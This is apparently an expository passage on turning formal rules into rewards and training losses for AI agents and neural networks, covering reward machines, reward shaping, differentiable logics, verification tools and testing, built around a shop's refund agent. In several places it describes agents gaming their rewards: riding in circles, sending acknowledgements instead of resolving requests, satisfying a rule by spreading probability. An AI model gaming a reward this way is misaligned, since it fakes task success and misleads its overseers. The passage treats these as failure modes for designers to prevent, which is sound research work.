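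3. Within these regions, choose smaller ones that still satisfy the rule and allow only one action in each state.
4. Give 1 at each step while the agent is in a chosen region and takes the allowed actions. If it takes any other action there, give 0 forever afterwards.

R2 shows why the third step is necessary. Suppose a new request arrives after each answer, so the agent moves back and forth between "answer owed" and "nothing owed". When it owes an answer, it can answer or wait. The two states form a region in which the agent can satisfy R2, but an agent that waits forever also stays in that region. A machine that rewarded the agent just for being there would give full reward to an agent that never answers the customer. Allowing only "answer" in the "answer owed" state fixes this.

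The restriction also gives 0 to an agent that always waits one step before answering, even though that agent obeys R2. The definition allows this because the translation must keep some of the rule's best policies, but not necessarily all of them.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine can record the ones that have occurred and compute the regions from those. A new transition cancels any earlier penalty. With probability 1, the agent eventually sees every transition that can occur in a region where it stays. But the machine needs separate states for different sets of recorded transitions, and 20 transitions have more than a million possible sets. When the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs at most one more state than the rule's automaton, for the penalty.

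This result is consistent with the one about labels because Alur and colleagues asked for one machine that works in every environment, while Le and colleagues build a new machine for each set of states and actions. If b holds only at every 10,000th step, a machine that reads only labels can't distinguish a long gap from a permanent stop. The machine of Le and colleagues can detect from the states that the agent is on a path back to b, so it can give a reward of 1 throughout. Because that machine is built for particular states and actions, a shop that adds a second queue to its system would have to translate R2 again.

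### Learning the best policy only in the limit

For discounted rewards, some algorithms guarantee, with high confidence, a limit on how many times they output a policy that isn't nearly optimal. This limit can be calculated in advance because it doesn't depend on the unknown probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has such a guarantee for safety rules.

Suppose an agent must choose between two payment programs. One never fails, while the other breaks the rule once in a million uses. In 1,000 trials, the agent has about a 99.9% chance of seeing no failure, so the programs look the same. But over an endless run the faulty program is certain to fail, so the wrong choice reduces the probability of obeying the rule from 1 to 0. More trials don't solve the problem in general, because the fault could always be rarer.

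A guarantee in the limit is still possible. Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the allowed error is 1/k, and the probability that the round fails is at most 1/k². For any MDP, there is a discount factor above which the best discounted policies are also best on average, and the sequence eventually passes it. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Every policy the method returns is therefore optimal from some round onwards, but there is no way to tell when that round has been reached. In the example with the colleague, the discount factor passes 0.9989 at about round 940. If the colleague took 1,000 steps, it would pass the corresponding threshold at about round 9,500.

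Two papers from 2026 present methods that learn reachability directly, without translating it into rewards. These methods also help with other LTL rules, because an optimal policy only has to reach a part of the combined MDP from which it can satisfy the rule with certainty.

Palasamudram and colleagues use an algorithm that works in stages. At stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and it aims for an error of at most 1/2ᵏ. Once the assumption is true and the error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, any policy within that error of the best must be optimal. They describe the earlier guarantee as covering only the policies' values, although under Le and colleagues' theorem all the policies are also eventually optimal. The new result does relate the stage at which the policies become optimal to properties of the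 MDP.

The worst case is still very slow. For 10 states, 2 actions and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the general formula guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻⁵⁸, which would require 193 stages. But in tests on nine standard benchmarks, the policies' success rates settled at a median of stage 2. On one benchmark, the learner had a good policy long before the calculated bounds on the success probability began to converge, around stage 16.

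*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents Quasar, the first reachability algorithm to have a guarantee in the limit without estimating transition probabilities. It stores one value for each state-action pair, so 1,000 states and 10 actions require 10,000 values instead of up to 10 million transition estimates. Quasar is based on ordinary Q-learning, which relies on discounting to make its errors shrink. The proof for Quasar instead uses the expected time until a run ends.

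Quasar therefore needs an MDP in which the agent can't postpone the end forever. A refund agent that can always choose to wait doesn't meet this condition. The standard fix is to merge each region where the agent could stay forever into a single state, but this requires knowing which transitions are possible.

### Rewards for making progress

A reward derived from a logical rule is usually sparse. If the refund agent gets no reward until a customer has an answer, it may try many useless actions before its first reward. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called *reward shaping*. This is another translation, from one reward to another, and it can also change which policy is best.

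In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a well-known failure. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving closer but didn't penalize it for moving away, and the agent learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

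F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains of these, and it shrinks to 0 as n grows. Every run from the same initial state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies and the differences between their values stay the same.

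Suppose the shop rewards its agent for opening a ticket, which is a step towards answering a customer. With a plain bonus, the agent could collect rewards all day by opening and closing tickets. If an open ticket has potential 1 and a closed one 0, then with γ = 0.99 the agent gains 0.99 for opening a ticket and loses 1 for closing it. Closing the ticket one step later discounts that loss to 0.99, so the agent gains nothing overall.

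If runs end after a finite number of steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and the agent may try to finish in a state with a high potential. Giving all final states the potential 0 prevents this. With average rewards, the designer can use γ = 1. The extra rewards over t steps then add up to Φ(sₜ) − Φ(s₀), which doesn't affect the average in the limit. The shop could therefore add such rewards to a correct machine for R2 without changing the value of any policy. Shaping can't repair an incorrect translation, because it also preserves an incorrect ranking of policies.

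Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, if F doesn't have this form, then for some transition probabilities and some original reward, no policy that is best after shaping was best before. The simplest case is a bonus that depends on the action. Suppose two actions lead to the same state, and the original reward is 0.5 higher for the second. A bonus of 1 for the first action then makes it the better choice. Like the definition of an optimality-preserving translation, the theorem requires the method to work for every set of transition probabilities. A designer who knows more about the environment may be able to use other bonuses safely.

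Extensions of the method need their own proofs. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any extra reward into a potential that also depends on the action and the time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change the best policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the classical guarantee covers fixed potentials, whereas many current systems change their extra rewards during training. Shaping may also fail to speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that its benefit depends on the learner's initial estimates and the original rewards.

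### When the learned policy is only nearly best

Training usually produces a near-optimal policy, and an optimality-preserving translation guarantees nothing about such a policy. For example, a reward could give the correct policy the maximum value of 1 and a useless policy 0.999. A learner that stopped 0.001 short of the maximum might then return the useless policy.

Alur and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A reduction is *robust* if, for every ε > 0, there is an ε′ > 0 such that any policy within ε′ of the best value for the new objective is within ε of the best value for the old one. The definition allows ε′ to depend on the transition probabilities, so a learner may not know how small ε′ must be for a given ε.

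Potential-based shaping is robust with ε′ = ε, because it changes the value of every policy by the same amount. Le and colleagues' translation is also robust with ε′ = ε. They prove that a policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the rule, and that the two have the same maximum. So if a policy's average reward is within 0.01 of the maximum, its probability of satisfying the rule is too.

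No such reduction exists from safety or reachability to discounted rewards, even if the designer may also add states and actions to the MDP (as long as each step of the new MDP uses at most one step of the original). This is because small errors in the transition probabilities have only a small effect on discounted rewards but can have a large effect on the probability of satisfying these rules.

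Suppose an agent must never enter an unsafe state. It can stay where it is, which is safe, or make a jump that always ends in the unsafe state. The best policy is to stay, which obeys the rule with probability 1. Now suppose the probabilities change by one in a million, so that each step of staying has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and each jump has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to permanent safety. An agent that stays forever is now certain to fail eventually, so the best policy is to jump. In the original MDP, that policy obeys the rule with probability 0.

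Alur and colleagues use this kind of example to prove the result. The translator isn't given the probabilities, so it must produce the same discounted reward for both versions. A best policy for that reward in the second version is also nearly best for it in the first, because small changes in the probabilities change the expected discounted reward only slightly. If the reduction were robust, the policy would therefore be nearly best for the rule in both versions, which is impossible.

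Limit-average rewards are as sensitive to small changes as the rules are, so the theorem doesn't apply to Le and colleagues' translation. This sensitivity is why learning from average rewards has a guarantee only in the limit. The theorem also leaves open whether a reduction to discounted rewards could preserve the best policies without being robust, if the designer can change the MDP.

### Training an agent that sometimes loses a request

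Robustness is of limited use for R2. Suppose training produces an agent that answers promptly but permanently loses one request in a million. If requests keep arriving forever, it is certain to lose one eventually, so the probability that it obeys R2 is 0, the same as for an agent that never answers anyone. Le and colleagues' reward machine also gives both agents an average of 0, so the reward doesn't favor the better one. The guarantee about nearly best policies is true, but it doesn't help here because no agent with a constant error rate is nearly best.

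The shop can make the rule less fragile by limiting it, for example by requiring an answer within two days to each of the next 1,000 requests. The agent that loses one request in a million then succeeds with probability about 0.999, while the one that never answers still has probability 0. If every training run has the same length and the agent receives its only reward at the end, discounting multiplies all scores by the same number, so ranking agents by discounted reward gives the same order as ranking them by probability of success. The earlier impossibility proof doesn't apply because it relies on delays of unlimited length.

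*Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) reports that most work that derives rewards from logic uses LTLf, the version of LTL for finite traces. Under LTLf, R2 requires an answer to every request before the run ends. Even a perfect agent will fail if a request arrives too near the end, so the shop should stop sending new requests some time before then.

All these results also assume that the labels are right. A program must determine when the event *answer* has occurred, and Olivieri and colleagues warn that designers usually treat this program as a black box, which can lead to errors. If it counts an automatic "We have received your message" as an answer, the agent can get full reward by acknowledging every request and resolving none. Olivieri and colleagues propose writing conditions such as "the object weighs less than 10" directly into the formula, so that a solver can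 evaluate them without custom code for each one. This makes the conditions easier to inspect, but someone still has to decide what counts as an answer.

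## Building constraints into a trained model

Even with the right rewards and labels, training produces a large collection of numbers, the *weights* of a neural network, and no single weight represents R1 or R2. Unlike CompCert, training has no fixed translation rules that a proof could cover one by one. It starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The final weights depend on the data, on random choices and on when training stops, and no theorem connects them to the text of a rule.

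In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits under the rule that small changes to an image must not change the answer. In one experiment, they trained five networks with the same data and the same translation of the rule but different random seeds. On average, a verifier could prove that a network obeyed the rule for 10.4% of the test images, with a standard deviation of 21.6 percentage points across the five. One network near 50% and four near zero would produce similar figures.

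### Turning a logical constraint into a loss

A *differentiable logic* translates a constraint into a loss, so that training reduces violations along with ordinary errors. Unlike the rewards for temporal rules, which judge whole runs, this loss usually judges the network's output for one input at a time. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, use these rules:

| Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|
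| t ≤ t′ | max(t − t′, 0) |
| t ≠ t′ | a fixed positive number if t = t′, otherwise 0 |
| φ and ψ | loss of φ + loss of ψ |
| φ or ψ | loss of φ × loss of ψ |

DL2 has no separate rule for "not". It rewrites the constraint first, for example by turning "not (t ≤ t′)" into "t′ < t".

Suppose a network reads a refund request and outputs a payment of y dollars and a number q between 0 and 1. The shop's software asks a manager for approval when q is at least 0.9. The constraint is "y ≤ 100 or q ≥ 0.9". If the network outputs y = 130 and q = 0.7, the first part has a loss of 30 and the second a loss of 0.2, so the loss for the whole constraint is their product, 6. Lowering y to 120 reduces this loss to 4, while raising q to 0.8 instead reduces it to 3. Training uses the slopes of the loss with respect to y and q to adjust the network's weights.

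Fischer and colleagues prove that the loss is 0 exactly when the constraint holds. Because no loss is negative, a sum of two losses is 0 only if both are 0. A product is 0 only if at least one of the losses is 0.

But training also has to fit the data, and the two aims can conflict. Suppose past employees paid $130 for a certain kind of request, and the rule is that the payment y must satisfy y ≤ 100. If the total loss is (y − 130)² + 10 × max(y − 100, 0), its minimum is at y = 125, so even perfect training would produce a network that breaks the rule. The weight on the rule would have to be at least 60 to bring the payment down to $100.

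*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) objects that the theorem about zero loss is of little use because in practice the loss never reaches exactly 0. A large unapproved payment can also produce only a small loss. With y = 1,100 and q = 0.899999, the loss is 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001, yet the software pays $1,100 without asking a manager. Capucci and colleagues respond with a logic that has degrees of truth, and prove that the loss matches the degree to which a constraint holds. Their theorem covers constraints without "for all" or "there is". It gives small losses a meaning, but the software's decision whether to pay is still yes or no.

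A constraint usually has to hold for many inputs that are not in the training data, so DL2 trains in two alternating steps. A search program looks near each training example for an input that violates the constraint, and the training program then changes the weights to reduce the loss on that input. The search may miss violations, so even a loss of 0 on every input it finds would not prove that the model satisfies the constraint.

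For some rules, a designer can guarantee compliance by adding a final layer that can produce only permitted outputs. To enforce y ≤ 100, the layer could replace y with the smaller of y and 100. The output then satisfies the rule regardless of how the model was trained.

### Logical laws that a loss can't keep together

In DL2, "φ and φ" has twice the loss of φ, although the two are logically equivalent. If a shop's policy states the $100 limit in two places and a translator copies both, a payment of $130 produces a loss of 60 instead of 30. Two equivalent specifications can therefore produce different networks, even with the same data and random seed. Changing the unit from dollars to cents also multiplies the loss by 100 without changing the rule.

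Using the larger of two losses for "and" would fix the repetition, but training would then get no signal about the rule with the smaller loss. If a network breaks one rule by 30 and another by 20, the loss is 30, and reducing the second violation doesn't change the loss until the first has fallen to about 20.

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, studied this trade-off for robots that learn from temporal rules. They use scores instead of losses, so higher is better, and a score of at least 0 means the rule holds. A translation of "and" is *shadow-lifting* if raising any one part's score raises the total when all parts start with equal scores. They show that this property conflicts with *idempotence* (repetition changes nothing) and *associativity* (grouping doesn't matter).

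If grouping doesn't matter, one can first combine the equal scores in each of the lists 1, 1, 1.1 and 1, 1.1, 1.1. If repetition also changes nothing, both lists reduce to 1, 1.1 and get the same total. But the second list has one more improved part, so its total should be higher under shadow-lifting.

Each common translation gives up at least one of the three properties:

| Translation of "and" | Repetition changes nothing | Grouping doesn't matter | Shadow-lifting |
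|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score (Gödel logic) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product of truth values | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of losses (DL2) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's weighted average | Yes | No | Yes |

They also prove that no translation can be idempotent, smooth everywhere and *sound* all at once. Sound here means that the total is at least 0 exactly when every part is. Suppose one of two parts scores exactly 0 and the other is positive. Making the first slightly negative must make the total negative, so by continuity the total must already be 0. It stays 0 as the positive score changes, so its slope with respect to that score is 0. The same holds with the parts swapped. A smooth total would therefore be almost flat near the point where both scores are 0. But idempotence requires two scores of 0.01 to give a total of 0.01, and an almost flat total would rise by much less than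 that.

Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, provide the common language needed to compare such logics properly. The user writes a constraint once and then chooses how to translate "and", "or" and the rest. The language also includes "for all", which DL2 had handled outside its formal language. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, checked the properties of seven logics in the proof assistant Rocq and found that none has all the desirable ones. They also exposed errors in earlier pen-and-paper proofs. For instance, comparisons in some of the logics must produce truth values between 0 and 1, but the scaling meant to ensure this was wrong.

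### When attacks miss most violations

Researchers often test a trained network by attacking it, which means searching for a nearby input that breaks the rule. Flinkow and colleagues compared such attacks with Marabou, a verifier that considers every input within the permitted distance. They also tested their own logic, QLL, which replaces "the larger of two losses" with a smooth approximation. These are some of their averages over five runs:

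| Rule | Logic | Attack found no violation | Verifier proved the rule | Verifier undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes don't alter the digit | Gödel | 94.7% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| | DL2 | 70.4% | 10.4% | 26.4% |
| | QLL | 67.7% | 46.0% | 30.0% |
| Clothing is never mistaken for footwear, or the reverse | DL2 | 99.8% | 31.0% | 36.6% |
| | QLL | 99.0% | 87.2% | 12.0% |

In the first row, attacks failed on almost 95% of the images, although the verifier found violations for more than 99% of those it checked. This is probably partly because an attack follows the slope of the loss, and in many of these logics the slope is 0 wherever the rule already holds, so the attack has no direction to search in. QLL keeps a slope there, so its lower attack score in the first experiment comes with a much higher rate of proofs.

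Flinkow and colleagues call their experiments purely demonstrative because the networks and rules are simple. They also can't fully explain why QLL does better, and they have no theorem showing that a network with a low loss satisfies the rule.

A network can also obey a rule in a useless way. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which one rule prohibited counting a rotated image as a 9. A training method called Semantic Loss achieved 100% compliance by spreading probability across the other digits instead of identifying the intended one. Like the rule that the refund agent satisfies by paying nobody, this rule excludes a wrong answer but doesn't require the right one.

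### One specification for training, verification and proof

A team that trains a network under a rule, verifies the network and then proves something about the surrounding system normally writes the rule three times, once for each task. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, point out that only an informal judgement connects the three versions. In their language, also called Vehicle, the team writes the rule once, and a compiler turns it into a loss for training, queries for the verifier Marabou and a statement for a proof assistant.

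In their example, a neural network steers a car along a straight road 6 metres wide in a cross-wind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

Let p be the car's previous position, measured from the middle of the road, and p′ its current position. Let s and s′ be the corresponding sensor readings, and c the change in velocity that the network chooses. The required rule is

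|c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25, whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25.

In the last step, the car's own velocity and the wind moved it by p′ − p. The next movement differs only by c and the change in the wind, so the next position is within 1 metre of 2p′ − p + c. Sensor errors can make 2s′ − s differ from 2p′ − p by at most 0.75 metres. The car therefore stays within 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres of the middle of the road, which is the distance to the edge. By induction, this holds for every later step.

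Networks learn better from inputs on a standard scale, so the software converts each reading s, in metres, to (s + 4)/8 before passing it to the network. The range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. If x₀ and x₁ are the converted values of s′ and s, one of the two violations the verifier has to rule out is c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25. An expert on cars could check the rule in metres but would have trouble recognising it in this form.

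Daggitt and colleagues call this the *embedding gap*. The full proof needs three statements:

1. Any controller that obeys the rule in metres keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that obeys the converted rule gives a controller that obeys the rule in metres.
3. This particular network obeys the converted rule.

Proof assistants are good at the first and network verifiers at the third, but neither suits the second. Vehicle handles it by including the conversion in the specification and calculating the converted rule itself. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle translates it back into metres.

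The loss only makes the network more likely to pass verification. The guarantee comes from checking the finished weights, as in translation validation. If the check fails, the team trains the network again. Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof assistant rejects the result if someone retrains the network after verification.

Daggitt and colleagues have proved in the proof assistant Agda that the translations into losses and verifier queries are sound, but they have not proved this for the translation for proof assistants. Users also have to trust Marabou's answers. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, and the theory assumes exact real numbers, whereas computers round. The car's software must also use the same conversion as the specification, because if it divided by 10 instead of 8, the theorem would describe a different controller.

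The first version exported proofs only to Agda. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, added Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and proved the car safe in all four. They also modelled a medical device with a neural controller in continuous time and proved in Rocq that it stays safe indefinitely. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, leaves facts about the patient as parameters, so the same specification can apply to different patients.

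### When one network replaces another

Companies often make a trained network smaller before using it. *Quantization* stores its weights with fewer digits, *pruning* removes weights that contribute little, and *distillation* trains a smaller network to imitate the larger one. Each method produces a different network, so a constraint proved for the original may not hold for the new one.

Suppose a simple network calculates a payment by multiplying a customer's claim by a weight of 0.33, and claims never exceed $300. The highest payment is $99, which is within a $100 limit. If quantization rounds the weight to the nearest eighth, 0.33 becomes 0.375 and the highest payment becomes $112.50. Tests with claims below $266 would not reveal the problem. Rounding to the nearest 1/128 would give a weight of about 0.328 and a highest payment of $98.44, which is within the limit.

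Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, compare two standard definitions of equivalence for networks:

- **ε-equivalence:** for every input in a given range, the outputs differ by less than ε.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** for every such input, both networks give their highest score to the same class.

In the refund example, the original never pays more than $99, so ε-equivalence with ε = 1 would preserve the $100 limit. The coarse rounding changes payments by up to $13.50, so it fails this test. If the original could pay exactly $100, no positive ε would guarantee the limit. Top-1 equivalence suits networks used only for classification, but two networks can give the same top class with very different scores. If other software acts on the scores, as in the earlier rule about q, top-1 equivalence isn't enough.

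Checking either kind of equivalence is coNP-complete for networks built from *ReLU* units, which replace negative numbers with 0, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Calculating the range of each network's outputs separately is simple, but it can give a very loose bound on their difference. For example, when x is between 0 and 10, 2x is between 0 and 20, and 2.01x is between 0 and 20.1. These ranges alone show only that the outputs differ by at most 20.1. Calculating the range of the difference, 0.01x, shows that they differ by at most 0.1.

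VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, tracks such differences through the layers of both networks at once. For ε-equivalence, its median speedup was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons with other tools. The method doesn't help with Top-1 equivalence, because a tiny difference can change the winning class when two scores are nearly tied. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition based on the networks' confidence, which avoids these near-ties. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for experiments at CERN, VeryDiff was typically over 300 times as fast as the leading general verifier.

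A team can instead verify the original constraint again on the smaller network. To save work, *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of the first proof, which record combinations of active and inactive ReLU units that can't lead to a violation. These parts often remained valid after quantization, but pruning changed the network's internal behaviour more, so the new search took more computation. The method was still too slow overall, partly because it used an ordinary solver for linear constraints.

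Size remains a serious limit. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues report that specialised solvers can verify some properties of single networks with up to millions of neurons, while the largest network verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred. VeryDiff works on feed-forward ReLU networks, not the transformers behind current language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a *circuit*, a part of a transformer that performs a particular task, matches a short symbolic program on a specified set of inputs. When the solver handles the circuit directly, its proof applies to exact arithmetic, so separate tests have to cover rounding in the software that runs the model.

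### Written principles for language models

Many of the rules for language models are written in ordinary language. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution, which describe how their models should behave. No compiler translates these documents into behaviour, so developers train models to follow them. Anthropic introduced one method, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticises and revises its own draft answers according to written principles, and the company trains it on the revisions. A model then judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and these judgements supply a reward for further training. People can also use such a document as a guide when they write or rate example answers.

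A principle is therefore interpreted several times before it affects the weights. If the raters or the judging model misread a sentence, training can teach that misreading very effectively. Some principles are also harder to judge precisely than others. According to *SpecEval* (2025), the Model Spec ranges from explicit limits, such as avoiding extremist content, to traits such as empathy and "rational optimism". Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether an answer is rationally optimistic.

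Principles can also conflict. Suppose the shop's refund agent must explain any delay honestly and obey R3, which forbids revealing whether a customer is on the fraud list. If a listed customer asks why their refund is late, a full explanation breaks R3 and an evasive one breaks the honesty rule. If both rules were formulas, a solver would detect the conflict. During training, raters may resolve it differently, and the model may learn a mixture of their choices.

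SpecEval measures how well models follow their own providers' published documents. It covers 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. For each statement in a document, one model writes test prompts, the model under test answers them, and a third model judges whether the answers comply.

An audit tests the finished model against the specification's text, whatever happened during training. But if two statements in the specification conflict, an answer that follows one may count as a failure under the other, so a low score doesn't always mean training failed. The judge may also misread a principle in the same way as the model that helped with training, which would raise the score. OpenAI updates its specification frequently, so an auditor has to use the version that applied when the company trained the model.

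### What a clean test result can show

Suppose the shop tests its agent on n requests and finds no violation of R1. Let p be the probability that the agent breaks the rule on a randomly chosen request. If the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A higher violation rate would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/n:

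| Tests without a violation | Upper limit on the rate | Violations this would allow at 10,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 every 100 days |

The limit applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the tests. If 1% of real customers try to trick the agent and always succeed, but the tests include no such customers, the agent will break the rule on 1% of real requests however many tests it passes. Near-copies aren't independent tests, so ten rewordings of each of 300 requests may provide little more evidence than the 300 originals. If the judge notices only half of all violations, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limit also holds only if the agent behaves the same way in use as in tests, and any retraining or quantization calls for new tests.

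R3 needs a different kind of test because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two different replies to the same message don't prove a leak. The shop has to compare how often each reply occurs for listed and unlisted customers. If the agent sends "We need more time" to 50% of one group and 52% of the other, the shop would need about 9,800 conversations with each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.
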